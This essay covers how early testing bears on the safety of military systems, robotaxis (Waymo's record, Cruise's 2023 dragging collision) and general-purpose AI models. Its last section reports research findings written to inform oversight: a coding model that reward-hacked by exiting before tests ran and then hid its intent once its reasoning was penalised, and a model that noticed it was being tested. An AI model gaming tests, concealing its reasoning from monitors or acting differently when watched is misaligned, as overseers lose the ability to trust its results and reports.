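For developmental testing, the Department of Defense suggests asking companies for several bids that differ in how much they share. Suppose a supplier offers a detector for $10 million without its training data, or $11 million with it. If testers would need an extra $2 million of trials to compensate for the missing data, the $11 million bid is cheaper overall. Testers can estimate the cost of those extra trials, so they need to be involved before the department chooses a supplier.

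Records of how a model performed across versions can also help testers decide how much to test. If a detector's score in fog rose steadily over ten versions, testers have some reason to expect similar behaviour in slightly thicker fog. If the score rose and fell unpredictably with each retraining, they should test much more widely and expect surprises after later updates. A supplier that keeps only the final score cannot provide this evidence later.

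### Helping with a design and judging it

Early involvement can weaken the independence that makes a tester's final judgement believable. A tester who suggests moving a robot's scanner closer to the ground early in the project may be reluctant to report two years later that the scanner still misses people.

Congress asked the Defense Science Board to consider putting developmental and operational testing under one office. Supporters of a merger expected more consistent instructions and a single person to advise the Secretary. The board recommended keeping the offices separate. It argued that developmental testers have to work closely with a programme, while operational testers judge whether the product is ready. It expected a merger to damage one of these relationships without making testing faster.

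However, the separation puts the operational test office further from the engineers who develop new technology, so it may learn late which new test methods it needs. The board's answer was for the offices to collaborate early while keeping their separate roles.

Operational testers already do some early work under the 2024 manual, such as advising on requirements and contracts. Their independence depends on keeping some things separate, including the withheld data and their own line of reporting. This seems a reasonable compromise, because a tester can insist on a recorder in the robot without having a stake in what it records. Advising on the design itself is riskier, and different people should probably do it.

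### The cuts to the operational test office

On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to eliminate duties that the law does not require and reduce its staff. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) puts the savings at more than $300 million a year. Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant work that slowed weapons delivery.

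The office shrank from 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that it was back up to 45 authorised positions in January 2026. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, because some had ended or merged and the office decided that others no longer needed its oversight.

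The remaining staff told GAO that they had too many programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months because the department had stopped the work of the contractor that managed it. Continuous testing is vulnerable to such interruptions because it relies on evidence accumulating in one place over many years.

Staff warned that the cuts increase the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults. Their judgement is credible because they do the work, but GAO did not count how many weapons had reached troops with such faults. The full effect may take years to emerge, because a missed fault may appear only in combat.

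Oversight is most limited for the fastest development efforts. As of February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 efforts on the department's rapid prototyping and fielding route, according to a letter from two Democratic members of Congress (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Staff feared that the services could use this route to avoid operational tests. Congress has responded by requiring the department to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties.

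The office has removed its public annual reports from its website, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). Those reports described which weapons had performed poorly and why, so it is now harder for outsiders to check whether earlier testing leads to better results.

### Autonomous combat aircraft

The US Air Force's work on autonomous combat aircraft follows much of the recommended sequence. On 25 July 2023, software trained by machine learning flew an XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet, for three hours over Florida. The Air Force Research Laboratory reported that the software had first gone through millions of hours of simulation, flights on the crewed X-62A, trials with the Valkyrie's hardware, and ground tests.

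Simulation exposed the software to many situations cheaply. The X-62A then added real flight with a safety pilot. After that, the hardware trials could reveal delays or faulty connections before anyone risked the uncrewed jet.

The Air Force used a similar order for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will accompany crewed fighters. It began ground tests in May 2025, covering the engines, electronics, autonomy software and control stations. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew that August and Anduril's YFQ-44A in October. Anduril chose to make its first flight semi-autonomous, without an operator steering by stick and throttle, so it needed more of the software ready before take-off.

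The programme also separates the software that plans the mission from the software that keeps the aircraft flying, with a standard interface between them. In principle, engineers can then replace the mission software and keep much of their evidence about flight control. They still have to test the two together, because the new mission software may issue commands that the old software never did.

These flights show that a staged programme can get learned software into the air, but there are too few of them to show how often the software would fail in combat. By the formula for a test without failures, it takes about 300 successful flights with the same software to support even a claim of at most one serious failure in 100 flights.

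### Waymo's release decisions and crash record

Before it releases new driving software, Waymo reviews evidence against 12 criteria, which it described in 2025. They include predicted collision risk, performance in simulated emergencies, compliance with traffic rules and behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists. Safety and engineering managers consider the evidence together, so a good average crash rate should not hide a weakness on another criterion.

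One of the tests compares the software with a model of a very good human driver, who is never impaired and always watches the danger. In 2022, Waymo's researchers simulated 16 situations from real fatal crashes in which another road user had started the conflict. Waymo's software avoided 12 of the crashes and the model driver avoided 10. A difference of two crashes is weak evidence that the software is better than such a driver, but the test can reveal a serious weakness before release.

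After release, Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers. A fair comparison has to deal with several differences:

- **Place:** Waymo works in busy parts of cities, where crashes are more common. Researchers therefore give more weight to human crashes in the areas where its cars drive most.
- **Roads:** they leave freeways out of the comparison.
- **Reporting:** Waymo must report minor crashes that human drivers often never report to the police. For crashes with any injury, researchers assume that 32 per cent go unreported, so 100 recorded crashes become an estimated 147.

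In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million driverless miles. They found 85 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than expected from human drivers. Waymo's cars had been in very few such crashes, so the exact percentage was uncertain. The company's later figure of 95 per cent is based on much more driving, 271.3 million miles.

Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police reports. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, examined 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo vehicles and found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries than for human drivers. Waymo employees took part in both studies, but reporting errors alone would hardly explain such large differences.

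The record is good evidence that the cars are safer than average human drivers on the roads studied, but much weaker evidence of which part of Waymo's process made them safer. In 2026, cars running software approved through the same process kept driving into construction zones, so the process does not catch every fault before release.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped on top of her. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

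Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering firm Exponent to examine the technical causes. Exponent found that the car's software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. The software treated pulling over as the safe response. The woman's legs were still in a camera's view, but the software did not recognise that a person was under the car.

The failure was in the car's fallback of pulling over after a collision. Pulling over is sensible after many minor collisions, because a stationary car can block traffic or cause another crash, but it is dangerous when the car has not located the person it hit. A hazard analysis of when the command to pull over could be unsafe might have revealed this case before Cruise wrote the software. This is easier to see after the accident, but the analysis would not have required anyone to predict that another driver would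 throw a pedestrian into the car's path.

Road testing was unlikely to find the fault. When Cruise recalled 950 cars, it estimated that a similar collision with a serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a human driver. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision over that distance was 5 to 39 per cent. The cars would have had to drive 30 million to 300 million miles without such a collision to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was lower.

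Investigators at Quinn Emanuel also criticised Cruise for poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it believed Cruise had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report and paid a $500,000 fine, in addition to a $1.5 million penalty from the road safety regulator. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

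Although the concealment did not cause the injuries, it made it harder to learn from them, because a regulator who does not know that a car dragged someone cannot ask whether other cars might do the same. As in the Uber case, the company's design and its supervision both contributed to the failure.

### Why the records cannot isolate early assurance

Like Waymo, Cruise had described hazard analysis, extensive simulation and a safety case in its public safety reports, so more work before release may not explain Waymo's success. A few weeks before the San Francisco collision, Cruise reported 65 per cent fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers over its first million driverless miles. Anyone comparing the companies' published methods and average crash rates that September might have considered both successful.

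The companies also differed in ways that could affect safety just as much, such as their sensors, streets, rate of expansion and management. Waymo tests heavily after completing the design, so its good results could come from finding faults late, finding them early, or having fewer to begin with. No company with the same cars and staff started its safety work a year later, so there is no direct comparison to show the effect of starting early.

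Companies also choose what to publish. A developer may report that simulation found 1,000 problems without saying how many it missed, or describe a release process only after it has worked well. Developers that abandon a project early may publish nothing. GAO's comparison with leading companies has a similar weakness, because other companies may have involved testers early and still failed.

More useful evidence would come from recording when each fault entered the design, when it was found and by which test. If engineers found 90 faults before road testing and ten on the road, they could examine whether an earlier test should have caught the ten. Comparing similar teams within one company would be better still, particularly if managers introduced an early check to some teams before others. That would control for at least some differences in staff and tools.

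### General-purpose AI models

The methods in these programmes depend on knowing roughly what the system is for. A robotaxi is meant to work on particular streets, at particular speeds and in particular weather. But the developer of a general-purpose language model cannot list every use in advance, because the same model might write a poem, correct a computer program and answer a medical question.

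The Department of Defense excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning from its 2024 operational testing manual until suitable procedures mature, and leaves fuller treatment of both to later editions of its AI testing guidebook. The rules therefore fit image recognition systems much better than the generative models many people now use every day.

Some early checks still transfer to AI systems, such as examining training data before using it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters. Filtering greatly reduced the model's knowledge of the subject and made it resistant to later training on that subject for up to 10,000 steps, without noticeably harming its general abilities. But the model could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so filtering could not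 replace later safeguards.

Developers can also test a model while they are training it. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a document describing the model's tests, reports that early versions followed some harmful instructions, such as requests to help plan attacks. The company then discovered that it had accidentally left out a set of training examples intended to prevent this, an omission it could correct before release.

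Developers can also look for reward hacking during training. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a model learning to write software had found ways to pass tests without solving the problems. In one case it made the program exit before all the tests had run. The researchers used a second model to read the first one's written reasoning, where the plan to cheat was often explicit. This caught 95 per cent of the cheating in their evaluation, compared with 60 per cent for a monitor that saw only the model's actions.

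Researchers penalised a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. The model continued to cheat but often stopped mentioning it. A check that works during training can therefore lose its value if developers also train the model to pass it. Withholding an independent test set protects against a similar problem.

Other methods transfer poorly because they need a defined operating domain:

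| Early method | What it needs | Difficulty with a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that data cover all conditions | A list of important conditions | Users keep finding new tasks and ways to ask |
| Estimating a failure rate from random trials | Trials that resemble future use | Uses change, and some people deliberately search for failures |
| Proving a property for a set of inputs | A precise property and input range | Nobody can define "helpful but harmless" precisely for all text |
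| Switching to a safe fallback | A reliable sign of danger and a safe state | A refusal may be safe in a conversation, but stopping halfway through a task may not be |

A general-purpose model may also detect that it is being tested. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5's outputs sometimes stated that it appeared to be in a test. Unlike a car's braking distance, which is the same whether or not an engineer is measuring it, a model's behaviour may be more careful in a detected test than with a real user. If it is, passing 3,000 tests would not support the usual claim of at most one failure in 1,000 uses.

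The model is easier to validate when a company uses it for one job. If a hospital allows it only to summarise appointment notes, engineers can define the documents it will receive, identify harmful omissions and test on realistic notes. They can also prevent it from sending messages or changing records. The company that trained the model could not have done all this for every customer, which is why much of the validation has to start again when someone chooses a use for it.
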